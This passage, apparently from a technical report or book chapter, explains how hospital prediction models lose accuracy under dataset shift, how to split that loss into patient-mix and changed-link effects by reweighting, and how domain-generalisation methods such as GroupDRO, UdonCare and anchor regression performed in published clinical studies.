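This time the results were much closer to the developer's figures. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84 and did worse than the second at every site. The second version was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture.

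The differences between sites are probably due more to the patients than to the model. At Emory and MetroHealth, the typical visit without sepsis lasted about five hours. Many of these people were presumably in the emergency department with minor problems, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that the model would work better than Michigan's on the same ward.

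The thresholds differ too much for hospitals to safely copy them from one another. A score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not at the other three sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would miss more than the intended 40% of cases.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. If these patients count as missed, sensitivity falls to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alarm could have done little for patients who arrived with obvious sepsis, but a hospital needs the lower figures to estimate what share of all its sepsis cases the model will detect.

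Four sites are too few to predict the result at a fifth. The 95% interval around each AUROC, about ±0.01, reflects uncertainty about the patients at that site and leaves out variation between sites. The four scores average 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If scores across health systems follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a new site runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. A hospital that buys the model based on these results could find that it performs much like the earlier version.

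## Finding out which change caused the loss

When a model developed elsewhere performs badly at a hospital, the right remedy depends on the cause. Retraining with extra weight on older patients may help if the hospital has more of them than the training data, but not if its coders record heart failure differently. A tester can narrow down the cause by estimating how much of the drop in performance comes from a different mix of patients and how much comes from a changed relationship between history and diagnosis.

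### Splitting a loss by age

Suppose a next-visit model has these recalls, averaged over patients, in an invented source population.

| Age | Recall at the source | Share of source patients | Share of target patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 | 0.45 | 70% | 30% |
| Over 65 | 0.35 | 30% | 70% |

Suppose a model's recall is 0.45 for patients under 65 and 0.35 for older patients, and older patients make up 30% of those with the diagnosis at the source and 70% in the target. Overall recall at the source is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.42. If recall within each age group stayed the same in the target, overall recall there would be 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.38, so the older population alone would lower recall by 0.04. If the tester observes 0.33, something else caused the other 0.05 of the loss. The cause could be a change in coding, or an age difference that two groups are too coarse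 to show, such as a target whose over-65s are mostly over 85.

Measuring recall separately for each age group in the target population helps show where the model got worse. The observed recall of 0.33 could come from 0.40 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones, which would mean the model got worse at every age. It could also come from 0.45 and 0.28, which would mean the model got worse only for older patients.

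If only older patients are affected, the split also depends on the order of the calculation. If the tester changes the link before the mix, recall at the source's ages falls from 0.42 to 0.40, so the link accounts for 0.02 of the loss and the mix for 0.07. The target has more older patients and the model is worse on them, so part of the loss occurs only when both changes are present. Either order is therefore legitimate, and a report should state which one it used.

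The 0.04 may be impossible to recover if even a target-trained model finds only 35% of diagnoses in the over-65s.

### The same split for whole histories

Histories differ in too many ways for a table of groups, but reweighting does the same job. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of history x in the source and target. Let ℓ be the model's error on one patient, such as 1 minus recall, and let R_s(x) and R_t(x) be its average error on patients with history x in each place. Then

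E_t[ℓ] − E_s[ℓ] = {E_q[R_s(x)] − E_p[R_s(x)]} + E_q[R_t(x) − R_s(x)]

The part in braces is the effect of the mix, and the rest is the effect of the changed link. The only unknown is E_q[R_s(x)], the error the model would make on the target's histories if the source's link still held. It equals E_p[w(x) ℓ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so the tester can estimate it by weighting each source patient by w(x).

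Nobody can estimate p(x) or q(x) directly for thousands of codes, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The tester pools n_s source patients with n_t target patients and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If π(x) is its probability that a patient comes from the target, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

With 1,000 patients from each place, the example has 700 source and 300 target patients under 65, so π is 0.3 and the weight is 0.43. For patients over 65, π is 0.7 and the weight is 2.33. The model's weighted recall on the source patients is again 0.38.

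In practice, the steps are:

1. Score the model on target patients and on held-out source patients. Using its training patients would mix up overfitting with shift.
2. Train the classifier on histories alone, without the diagnoses to be predicted.
3. Compute each source patient's weight with a classifier that did not train on that patient.
4. Average the source errors as Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i, and subtract to get the two parts.
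5. Repeat everything on bootstrap samples to get intervals.

Splitting the source at random and comparing the halves is a cheap check, since both parts should come out near zero.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective number of patients is roughly (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 568 out of 1,000. If recall has a standard deviation of 20 points across patients and only 250 target patients have known outcomes, the 0.05 has a 95% interval of about ±0.03. The equation also requires an error that can be computed for each patient, such as recall@10, log loss or the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1). A tester can compute a weighted AUROC, but because AUROC compares pairs of patients, the scores of separate groups don't average to the overall score.

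### Where the split goes wrong

Reweighting fails when the populations barely overlap. If 2% of source patients and 50% of target patients are over 80, each older source patient gets a weight of 25, and 1,000 source patients give an effective sample size of only about 78. If the source has nobody over 80, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing the link only on kinds of patient that both places have. With equal samples, each source patient gets the weight π and each target patient gets 1 − π, so no weight exceeds 1. In the example, this creates a shared population that is half under and half over 65. If the target's recalls for these two groups are 0.40 and 0.30, recall falls from 0.42 at the source to 0.40 on the shared population, 0.35 with the target's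 link, and 0.33 on the real target. The change in the link accounts for 0.05 of the loss, as before, and the change in the mix accounts for 0.02 in the first step and 0.02 in the last. A large loss in the last step suggests that the target includes kinds of patient that were rare or absent in the training data.

Diagnosis codes make poor overlap likely even when the patients are similar. If a tester leaves ICD-10 codes unconverted, a single code is enough to identify a record as coming from after the switch, and every π will be close to 0 or 1. A few local coding habits can have the same effect. It is safer to run the classifier on a short summary of the history, such as age, sex, number of visits, codes per visit and a few dozen broad disease groups. Cai and colleagues allow any such summary, including the model's own internal features. But any difference the summary leaves out then counts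 as a changed link, so it helps to try several summaries and report how much the answer changes.

Differences that nobody measured cause the same confusion. Cai and colleagues show this with census data rather than health records. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict employment, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and their method attributed the loss to a change in the link between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no new training data from Maryland. In a simulation by Blaas and colleagues, high values of a measurement suggested disease in one group of patients and health in a second group. A model that wasn't given each patient's group did worse than guessing once the second group had grown from 40% to over 80% of patients, although nothing had changed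 within either group.

Even perfect data can't always show which change caused the loss. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, construct two cases with an identical loss. In one, the outcome becomes more common and this changes the measurements, while in the other, a change in the measurements alters the outcome. Only outside knowledge can distinguish them. In the flu winter described earlier, for example, only the frequency of pneumonia had changed, but a tester using a split on histories would find a changed link and might look for a new coding rule. For a single diagnosis, the tester can compare sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold. If they are the same in both places, a change in how common the diagnosis is may be the whole explanation.

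### Results from health records

A variable can differ greatly between two hospitals without affecting the model, so comparing their inputs is not enough to find the cause of a loss. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) measure how well a change in each variable explains where performance fell. Their example is a model that predicts readmission, trained on general patients and used on people with heart failure. If the loss comes from a few diagnosis codes becoming more frequent, the hospital still has to find out why. It may need to retrain the model if its patients are sicker, but if the difference is in how staff record diagnoses, it may be better to change the recording.

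Zhang and colleagues divide a loss among several causes. They draw a graph of which variables influence which, switch each part of it from source to target in every possible order, and average the resulting changes in error. If only older patients were affected in the earlier example, their method would average the two answers and assign about 0.05 of the loss to the mix and 0.04 to the link.

The researchers tested the method on predictions of intensive care deaths in the eICU database, with four Midwestern hospitals as the source and 250 patients from four Southern hospitals as the target. They removed older patients from the source to create a known shift. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients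 or on both datasets together. This is good evidence that the method can find a planted shift, but weaker evidence about real differences between regions, because the method assumes that the graph is right and includes every relevant variable.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) traced part of a model's loss of accuracy to a data error. They took a readmission model from an academic hospital and tested it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance. The data had 27 variables, with 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. Their method, SHIFT, pointed to the number of emergency visits as a cause of both the mix effect and the link effect. This suggested that the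 variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and the researchers found that the hospitals' data teams had extracted it differently. After they corrected it, the mix effect was no longer statistically significant.

SHIFT lists a variable as a possible cause of the loss when a test fails to reject that variable as an explanation. Tests reject less often when data are scarce, so a small hospital may get a long list of variables, most of which did not contribute to the loss.

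### Scoring patients by their similarity to the source

A model that performs worse on average at a new hospital may still work well for patients like those in its development data and badly for the rest. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose measuring each patient's similarity to the development data with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds records accurately if they resemble its training data and poorly otherwise, so a larger error indicates a less similar patient. The developers can train it once and give it to other hospitals without sharing patient records.

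To check whether the model still works on patients like those it was built for, the tester can then weight each new patient by their similarity to the development data divided by their similarity to the new hospital's data. To find out which of the new hospital's patients the model can serve, the tester can instead leave the patients unweighted and measure the model's performance separately on those who are similar to the development patients and those who are not. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set the cut-off so that 90% of development patients count as similar.

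They applied this method to deaths within 30 days of catheter-based heart-valve implantation, using the five Dutch hospitals with the most patients in a national registry. Of the 10,693 patients at these hospitals, 3.3% died. The researchers held out each hospital in turn and trained a logistic regression on the other four. In ordinary validation, the score differed from the development score at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5. Weighting shrank or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so most of the gap there came from the mix of patients. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar, then jumped in the least similar tenth.

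Hospital 5's death rate was still clearly lower than the development data's after weighting, at 2.8% (2.7% before weighting) against 3.4%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the link between patients' characteristics and death differs there, which weighting can't correct because it uses only the characteristics. But Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths, and the 95% interval around its death rate runs from about 1.9% to 3.5%, so chance could explain the difference. Hospital 5 also differed on one of the model's variables. Its doctors reached the heart through the groin in 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% elsewhere, so good matches for weighting may have been scarce.

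At all five hospitals, the Brier score was much worse for dissimilar patients. This partly reflects how the score works. A model that gives every patient in a group the correct average risk p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.029 if 3% die and 0.090 if 10% die. If dissimilar patients are sicker, their score will be worse even with a perfectly calibrated model. The AUROCs also differed between the groups, so the death rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

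Azizmalayeri and colleagues prefer the autoencoder to a classifier partly because logistic regression can only separate populations with a straight boundary. A classifier built from decision trees doesn't have that limit, though it still needs data from both hospitals. The autoencoder might work less well for next-visit models, because the registry model used about 16 characteristics, while a coded history has thousands of mostly empty entries. A long list of rare diagnoses is hard to reconstruct wherever the patient comes from, so a tester should check that the reconstruction error doesn't mainly reflect the number of codes.

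### Searching for the worst case in advance

A tester with no data from a new hospital can still look for changes that would harm the model. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a way to do this using patients from the original hospital. The tester chooses what may change, what must stay fixed, and what share of patients to keep. The method estimates the expected error for each kind of patient, then keeps the patients with the highest error without changing the distribution of the fixed variables.

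In one example, researchers tested a model that diagnoses current sepsis in emergency departments. They let the ordering of a laboratory test vary while holding demographics and the presence of sepsis fixed. Without that restriction, the search would mostly pick out patients of particular ages, and they would learn little about the effect of test ordering.

Staff ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. A search for the subgroup where the model performed worst selected 39% of 10,000 patients at Hospital A. Staff had ordered the test for 23% of this subgroup, so it must contain about four fifths of the Hospital A patients who had the test. The model's accuracy in the subgroup was close to its accuracy at Hospital B, so the search predicted that accuracy well using only Hospital A's data.

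This is probably because doctors at Hospital A ordered the test when they suspected sepsis, so the order itself helped predict sepsis. In the smaller worst-case subgroups, orders and sepsis were less closely related. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, but that even doubling the ordering rate would lower accuracy only slightly.

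Accuracy can hide missed diagnoses here because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate. The same search might give much worse results if it measured missed cases instead. The forecast also succeeded at just one hospital, which was in the same network, and a worst case may not match what a real hospital does. The search can't cover situations absent from the data, so emergency records can't show how a model would do in intensive care. Estimates for small subgroups are also unreliable.

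### Which tests staff order, and when

In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) use the name "clinical presence shift" for changes in when staff observe patients and what they record. Such a shift affects both parts of the split. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone, more records contain a lactate result, which changes the mix of inputs. Having a result also no longer suggests that a doctor was worried, which changes the link between inputs and diagnosis.

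Jeanselme and colleagues argue for including the timing of tests and the gaps between them, which many developers leave out because staff testing habits vary. They trained models on weekday admissions in MIMIC-III to predict death from the first 24 hours of laboratory tests, then tested them on weekend admissions. A network that also learned to predict which tests would come next, and when, did better under this shift than models that ignored the observation process. Patients admitted at weekends may also be sicker, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of staff habits.

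Pike's October 2026 study of deaths in hospital suggests that both sides are partly right. At the Boston hospital, adding the frequency and timing of measurements to their values and trends improved predictions in later years. The table shows the effect of the same addition elsewhere. Negative numbers mean lower log loss, and so better predictions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in log loss |
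| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, MIMIC-III | Boston, MIMIC-IV | −0.0056 |
| Boston, MIMIC-III | eICU, 204 hospitals | +0.0011 |
| eICU | Other eICU hospitals | −0.0040 |
| eICU | Boston, MIMIC-III | −0.0054 |
| eICU | Boston, MIMIC-IV | −0.0038 |

Timing patterns learned in Boston gave no clear benefit in eICU (95% interval −0.0009 to +0.0036) and did slight harm when every eICU hospital counted equally. Trends in the measured values transferred well. Adding them to the latest values lowered log loss in eICU by 0.0145 and raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.819.

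Timing learned from many hospitals helped in Boston, even when Pike cut the eICU training set to the size of the Boston one. Variety among hospitals therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients, though the databases also differ in other ways.

Pike then kept about a quarter of each eICU patient's measurements, chosen either at random or spread evenly over the 48 hours. The even spread lowered log loss by 0.043 for the Boston model with timing and by 0.007 for the one without. A hospital could therefore worsen a timing-based model's predictions by rescheduling tests, even if it ordered just as many. For next-visit models, the gaps between admissions and the number of codes per visit probably have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested that.

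### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Reweighting | Recalibration | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More patients of a kind common in the source | Can help | Helps if risks are too high or too low | Usually unnecessary |
| Patients nearly absent from the source | No | Rarely enough | Needed for those patients |
| A diagnosis becomes more or less common, but its patients look the same | Yes, by diagnosis instead of history | Yes | A few, to estimate the new rate |
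| Staff order or time tests differently | Only if the source includes similar habits | Partly | Needed if the change is large |
| The same history leads to different recorded diagnoses | No | Only if risks shift in a regular way | Needed |

None of these is the right answer to a wrongly extracted variable, which the hospital should simply correct.

In the census experiments by Cai and colleagues, the remedy depended on whether older people were scarce in the training data or missing from it. When people up to age 25 were over-represented, reweighting the same data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody older than 25, the researchers had to add older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The added labeled data don't always have to come from the new site. In the eICU test, data from older patients in the Midwest improved predictions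 in the South.

Recalibration changes predicted probabilities without adding information about individual patients. It normally leaves the ranking of patients for a single diagnosis unchanged. But it can change recall@10 in next-visit prediction, because raising every patient's predicted pneumonia risk moves pneumonia up some patients' lists and pushes other codes out of the top ten.

Pike compared recalibration with retraining after removing measurements from eICU records. With half the measurements left, recalibration alone made the model with timing better than the one without. With a quarter left, there was no clear difference between the two recalibrated models. When the last 12 hours were missing, recalibration reduced the timing model's disadvantage in log loss from 0.018 to 0.008. Retraining on equally sparse records made the timing model better again with either half or a quarter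 of the measurements. But it also made that model worse on complete records, by 0.004 and 0.018 respectively, so a hospital that retrains for a temporary shortage of tests should keep the old model for when testing returns to normal.

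## Training a model to withstand a shift

A hospital may discover a shift only after months of using a model, so researchers have tried to train models to withstand shifts from the start. Domain generalisation methods change how a model learns from source patients, without using any data from the population where it will be used. In some published studies, these methods recover most of the performance lost to a shift, but in others they do no better than ordinary training.

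### The baseline to beat

Ordinary training minimises the average error on pooled source patients. If those patients come from E groups, such as hospitals or periods, and L_e is the average error in group e, Rockenschaub and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

L = (1/E) Σ_e L_e

Pooling data from several hospitals is harder to beat than it looks because it already discourages some local shortcuts. If one hospital has many patients whose insurance doesn't cover insulin, as in the earlier example, a model trained on the pooled data lowers its average error by relying less on insulin and more on the diabetes code.

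Robust methods trade some average performance for a chance of better performance at a new site.

| | Error at A | Error at B | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1, but a robust method might select Model 2, on the assumption that a model which works equally well at hospitals A and B has learned patterns that also hold at hospital C.

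### Penalties for differences between groups

A neural network turns a patient's history into a list of numbers, called features, and predicts from those. Some methods try to make the features look alike in every group. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to guess a patient's hospital from the features, and trains the main network to make those guesses fail. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the average μ and covariance C of the features directly:

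L_CORAL = L + γ Σ_{A,B} (‖μ_A − μ_B‖ + ‖C_A − C_B‖²)

The sum runs over pairs of hospitals, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Matching features across hospitals can remove real differences between their patients. If the features had exactly the same distribution everywhere, the model's average predicted risk would also be the same everywhere. Kidney injury is more than twice as common in the Boston intensive-care data as in the Amsterdam data, so that average would be wrong for at least one of them. A variant called CondAdv reduces this problem by matching features only among patients with the same outcome.

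Other methods look for relations that hold in every group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which the same final classifier is the best one in each group. VREx (variance risk extrapolation) simply penalises unequal errors:

L_VREx = L + λ Var(L_1, …, L_E)

In the example, the variance is 0.01 for Model 1 and zero for Model 2, so VREx prefers Model 2 once λ exceeds 3.

Errors can also be unequal because some patients are harder to predict. With one prediction per stay, a model that gave everyone the correct average risk of kidney injury would have a cross-entropy of 0.48 in Amsterdam and 0.68 in Boston. VREx would penalise that difference, which a model can reduce by making worse predictions in Amsterdam.

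GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) aims to improve predictions for the group with the highest loss. It minimises Σ_e q_e L_e, where L_e is the loss on group e and the weights q_e add up to 1. After each step, it multiplies each weight by exp(η L_e) and rescales them all to add up to 1 again. With η = 0.01 and Model 1's errors, a thousand steps would raise hospital B's weight from 50% to 88%. The extra weight helps if the model underfits B's patients, but achieves little if they are simply harder to predict.

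MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) simulates a population shift during training. At each step it holds out some of the training groups and favours model updates that improve predictions for both the held-out groups and the rest.

### Groups made for health records

All of these methods require a group label for each patient. Hospital and year are the obvious choices, but patients who share a hospital or year can still differ greatly.

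Yang, Westover and Sun (2023), in *ManyDG*, treat every patient as a separate group. Their method trains on two records from the same patient. One network estimates a vector z from the first record, and another tries to rebuild the second record's features from z and the second record's true label. The vector z should therefore capture whatever stays the same in a patient and has nothing to do with the label. The method then removes it from the features v:

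h = v − z (v·z)/(z·z)

If v = (3, 1) and z = (1, 1), the part of v that points along z is (2, 2). Subtracting that part from v leaves h = (1, −1), and the model predicts from h alone.

This makes sense for sleep recordings, one of the tasks the method was built for, because a patient's sleep stage changes many times a night while the equipment stays the same. It is less clearly right for diagnosis codes. The invented woman has diabetes at all three admissions, so it is constant, but the model also has to predict it. Supplying the true label should make z less likely to include diabetes, but doesn't guarantee it. Yang and colleagues' main result is for drug recommendation in MIMIC, where the overlap between recommended and prescribed drugs (the Jaccard score) rose by 3.7%.

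*An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, by Wu, Yao and colleagues, derives the groups from the data. Its method, SLDG, clusters patients separately by each kind of information, such as age, diagnoses and treatments. It starts with two to ten clusters for each kind, then tries to split them further, keeping only new clusters of at least 500 patients. Each cluster gets its own small classifier, and the prediction for a new patient is an average of the classifiers' outputs, with more weight given to the nearest clusters. The separate classifiers are meant to account for signs that mean different things in different patients. Fever, for example, is normal in a viral infection but can be a bad sign in heart disease.

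SLDG also uses a language model trained on clinical text to represent each code by its name, so codes that never appeared in the source data still have usable representations. This might help at a new hospital even without the clusters.

UdonCare, the method of Hu and colleagues, takes its groups from the ICD-9 hierarchy, merging codes whose representations are similar. In MIMIC-III it formed one group for heart failure and one for hypertensive disease, but left several kinds of acute rheumatic fever separate. A patient belongs to every group in which they have a code. The method estimates a vector for the patient's combination of groups and removes it with the same projection as ManyDG. It redraws the groups every 20 passes through the data.

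The worry about ManyDG applies even more strongly to UdonCare, because its groups are the patient's old diagnoses, which are the best predictors of the next visit's codes. The projection doesn't ruin the predictions, perhaps partly because it removes only one direction from 64-dimensional features. UdonCare also trains a second classifier on the unprojected features and brings the two sets of predictions closer together.

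More detailed groups did not help consistently. When Hu and colleagues added the hierarchies for drugs and procedures, most scores rose or fell by less than a point. For readmission, the number of groups rose from 438 to 1,097, and the percentage of patients whose combination of groups matched another patient's fell from 89% to 54%. Nearly half of the patients were then in effect their own group, as in ManyDG.

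### The causal premise of Causal Healthcare Embedding

Luo and colleagues reweight the training visits to stop a model from relying on a treatment instead of the disease that matters, as in the insulin example. Their method, Causal Healthcare Embedding, chooses weights meant to make past diagnoses and past procedures independent of each other. It measures their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero if two variables are independent. Training alternates between choosing weights that lower HSIC and fitting the diagnosis model to the weighted visits.

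The argument assumes that nothing else affects both diagnoses and procedures. But age does, and so does severity, since sicker patients get more diagnoses and more procedures. Making diagnoses independent of procedures wouldn't remove the influence of age or severity.

The relation between dialysis and kidney failure probably shouldn't be removed either, since the two go together for sound medical reasons at every hospital. The weights would have to favour patients who have one without the other to make them independent, and those patients are few and unusual. The insulin example also doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the inputs are diagnosis and procedure codes, not prescriptions.

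A more basic problem is that the published formula computes HSIC within a single visit, while dependence is a property of a population. Nobody can tell from one patient whether diabetes and a procedure tend to occur together. The formula compares the numbers in a visit's diagnosis vector with one another, does the same for the procedure vector, checks whether the two patterns match, and averages the result over visits. This average doesn't measure whether diagnoses and procedures occur together across patients.

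Smaller weights can also lower this score without changing any relation in the data. The method multiplies both vectors by the visit's weight before computing HSIC, so as the weight shrinks, the numbers in each vector move closer together and the score falls with roughly the fourth power of the weight. A weight of 0.18 would cut the score about a thousandfold. Luo and colleagues report a reduction of more than a thousandfold as evidence that they have minimised the dependence, but nothing in the published training steps stops the weights from shrinking.

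Whatever the mechanism, next-visit diagnosis scores rose by an average of 10.1% across five networks when training and test patients had different insurance, and by 4.1% on a random split. The random-split gain shows that part of the benefit is unrelated to shift. The weights may act as regularisation (a restraint on overfitting), which would probably help more on the insurance split, where the training set was likely smaller. StageNet also raises the insurance-split average, with a gain of 17.5% against 5.8–12.7% for the other four networks. Shuffling the learned weights among the visits and retraining would be a fair test of the causal claim. If the gains remained, they would not come from breaking the relation between diagnoses and procedures.

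### Results for next-visit diagnoses

Hu and colleagues compared UdonCare with five other methods on the three shifts described earlier. The table shows how much of the weighted-F1 gap between the source-trained and target-trained models each method closed.

| Method | Insurance (MIMIC-III) | Time (MIMIC-IV) | Hospitals (eICU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DANN | 13% | 49% | 49% |
| CondAdv | 31% | 75% | 34% |
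| MLDG | 0% | 51% | 46% |
| IRM | 17% | 43% | 57% |
| ManyDG | 37% | 73% | 72% |
| UdonCare | 49% | 90% | 85% |

UdonCare raised weighted F1 by 2.8 points across insurance types, 7.2 across time and 7.9 across hospitals. If these results hold up, a hospital could recover most of the performance lost to a shift without collecting new data.

UdonCare's weak result on MIMIC-III was in weighted F1. In recall@10, it closed 87% of the gap there, 88% on MIMIC-IV and 73% on eICU. It may therefore have improved the ranking of codes more than the yes-or-no decisions that weighted F1 measures. On eICU, its recall@10 was only 0.08 points above ManyDG's, less than either method's standard deviation across training runs.

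### Results for death, kidney injury and sepsis

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five methods on predictions in intensive care, each time training on three databases and testing on the fourth. With three outcomes and four test databases, each method has 12 comparisons with ordinary training. The fifth method, Fishr, encourages the model to learn similarly from each group by matching how much its updates vary from patient to patient. The table summarises the changes in AUROC.

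| Method | Average change | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GroupDRO | +0.001 | +0.015 | −0.014 |
| CORAL | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.081 |
| MLDG | −0.010 | +0.010 | −0.061 |
| VREx | −0.038 | +0.071 | −0.148 |
| Fishr | −0.112 | +0.047 | −0.203 |

Only GroupDRO matched ordinary training on average. It was significantly better in two of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, though at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. VREx had the largest single gain, raising AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754. It lowered AUROC for the same outcome by 0.054 to 0.148 at the other three sites, and a hospital choosing VREx would have no way of knowing in advance which result to expect.

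Guo and colleagues asked the same question about shifts over time in their 2022 study of MIMIC-IV. They trained models to predict death, long stays, ventilation and sepsis, using data from 2008–2016 with each three-year period as a group, and tested them on data from 2017–2019. The training methods included IRM, CORAL, GroupDRO and adversarial training like DANN's. Some models were significantly better than those trained the ordinary way, and others were significantly worse. Guo and colleagues describe all the differences in AUROC as small, although they range from −0.003 to 0.050, and the upper figure is fairly large. They conclude that the methods failed to make the models more robust.

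Newer data had a clearer effect. Ordinary training on data from 2008–2016 gave an AUROC up to 0.049 higher than the same training on 2008–2010 alone, but still up to 0.071 lower than that of a model trained on patients from 2017–2019.

### Why the results disagree

The strength of the penalty probably explains part of the disagreement. Rockenschaub and colleagues drew it at random between 100 and 10,000 for CORAL, VREx and Fishr. In the example of two hospitals, λ = 100 would add 1.0 to Model 1's average error of 0.30, so the penalty would dominate training. Their range excluded penalties near zero, which might have prevented these methods' worst results. GroupDRO, which has no such penalty, did no harm.

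Guo and colleagues, by contrast, allowed weak penalties in their search and usually ended up selecting them, so their "robust" models were close to ordinary ones. This is expected when tuning on source patients, because a penalty that helps only in an unseen population will appear to hurt performance in the populations the tester can see. But poor tuning can't fully explain their results, because they also tried stronger penalties and found no gain.

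A weak baseline could explain much of the gain on next-visit diagnoses. Every method in Hu and colleagues' study beat ordinary training on all three shifts, including generic methods that gained nothing in the other two studies. Hu and colleagues mostly used the default settings of a public toolkit, whereas Rockenschaub and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings for each kind of network, and Guo and colleagues also tuned theirs. A network learning more than 4,500 codes from fewer than 6,500 patients can easily overfit, and then almost any added constraint will raise its score, whether or not it addresses shift.

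Reporting scores on held-out source patients would help separate the explanations. If UdonCare also adds seven points of F1 there, it is a better model in general, not a more robust one. Assigning patients to UdonCare's groups at random would also help, by testing whether the medical information in the groups matters. UdonCare scored higher each time Hu and colleagues compared it with groups from fixed levels of the hierarchy, but those groups also carry medical information.

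The number of training sites matters too. With three databases, VREx has to estimate a variance from three numbers, and the databases differ in almost everything. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that more sites might give some methods an advantage, though they note that ordinary training also seems to improve as hospitals are added. ManyDG and UdonCare make up for having few sites by creating hundreds or thousands of groups within the source data. But if the data come from one hospital, all the groups share the same coders and laboratories, so the model can't learn from them how another hospital's records would differ.

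Developers also tend to get better results from their own methods than others do. Wu and colleagues tested SLDG and ManyDG on predicting readmission in eICU, with the Midwest as the target, and so did Hu and colleagues.

| AUROC for readmission | Wu and colleagues, who built SLDG | Hu and colleagues, who built UdonCare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| ManyDG | 0.549 | 0.602 |
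| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.595 |
| UdonCare | – | 0.621 |
| Target-trained | 0.677 | 0.693 |

SLDG beat ManyDG by 0.074 in its developers' study but lost to it by 0.007 in the later study by Hu and colleagues, where it also ranked seventh of eight methods for predicting death in MIMIC-III. The two studies used different inputs, and SLDG uses only the latest admission, so the results may differ without an error in either study. UdonCare's lead also comes from its own developers' tests, and a hospital should expect a smaller one.

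The choice of target region may also exaggerate the gains, because a method has more room to improve where ordinary training does unusually badly. Wu and colleagues picked the Midwest because it had the largest gap in a pilot study, and Hu and colleagues used the same region.

### Anchor regression in nine databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for robust training. Its data combine nine intensive-care databases from the US, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. The outcomes were future blood creatinine and lactate levels, acute kidney injury and circulatory failure, not diagnosis codes.

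Anchor regression penalises a model for predicting too high or too low on average in any one database. Let m_e be the average of the actual value minus the prediction in database e, which has n_e observations. The method minimises

Σ_e [Σ_{i in e} (y_i − ŷ_i)² + (γ − 1) n_e m_e²]

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. Suppose a database has 1,000 observations, the squared errors average 0.25, and the predictions are 0.1 too low on average. The sum of squared errors is then 250, and setting γ = 4 adds a penalty of 30. Unlike VREx, anchor regression adds no penalty for a database whose patients are hard to predict, as long as the errors average to zero. That may be one reason it did better, though no study here compares the two directly.

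Londschien and colleagues used a linear version and a new version built from decision trees. They trained on up to six databases of mostly adult patients and reserved three unusual ones for testing: a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser data. For creatinine, the tree version lowered the squared error by about 1% in four databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. For kidney injury, AUPRC rose by about 4% in the children's hospital.

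These percentages look small, so Londschien and colleagues also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train a model as good as the one trained on outside data. With the right penalty, that number roughly doubled for some databases, including MIMIC-III. The children's hospital gained relatively little, because a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients already matched the outside model.

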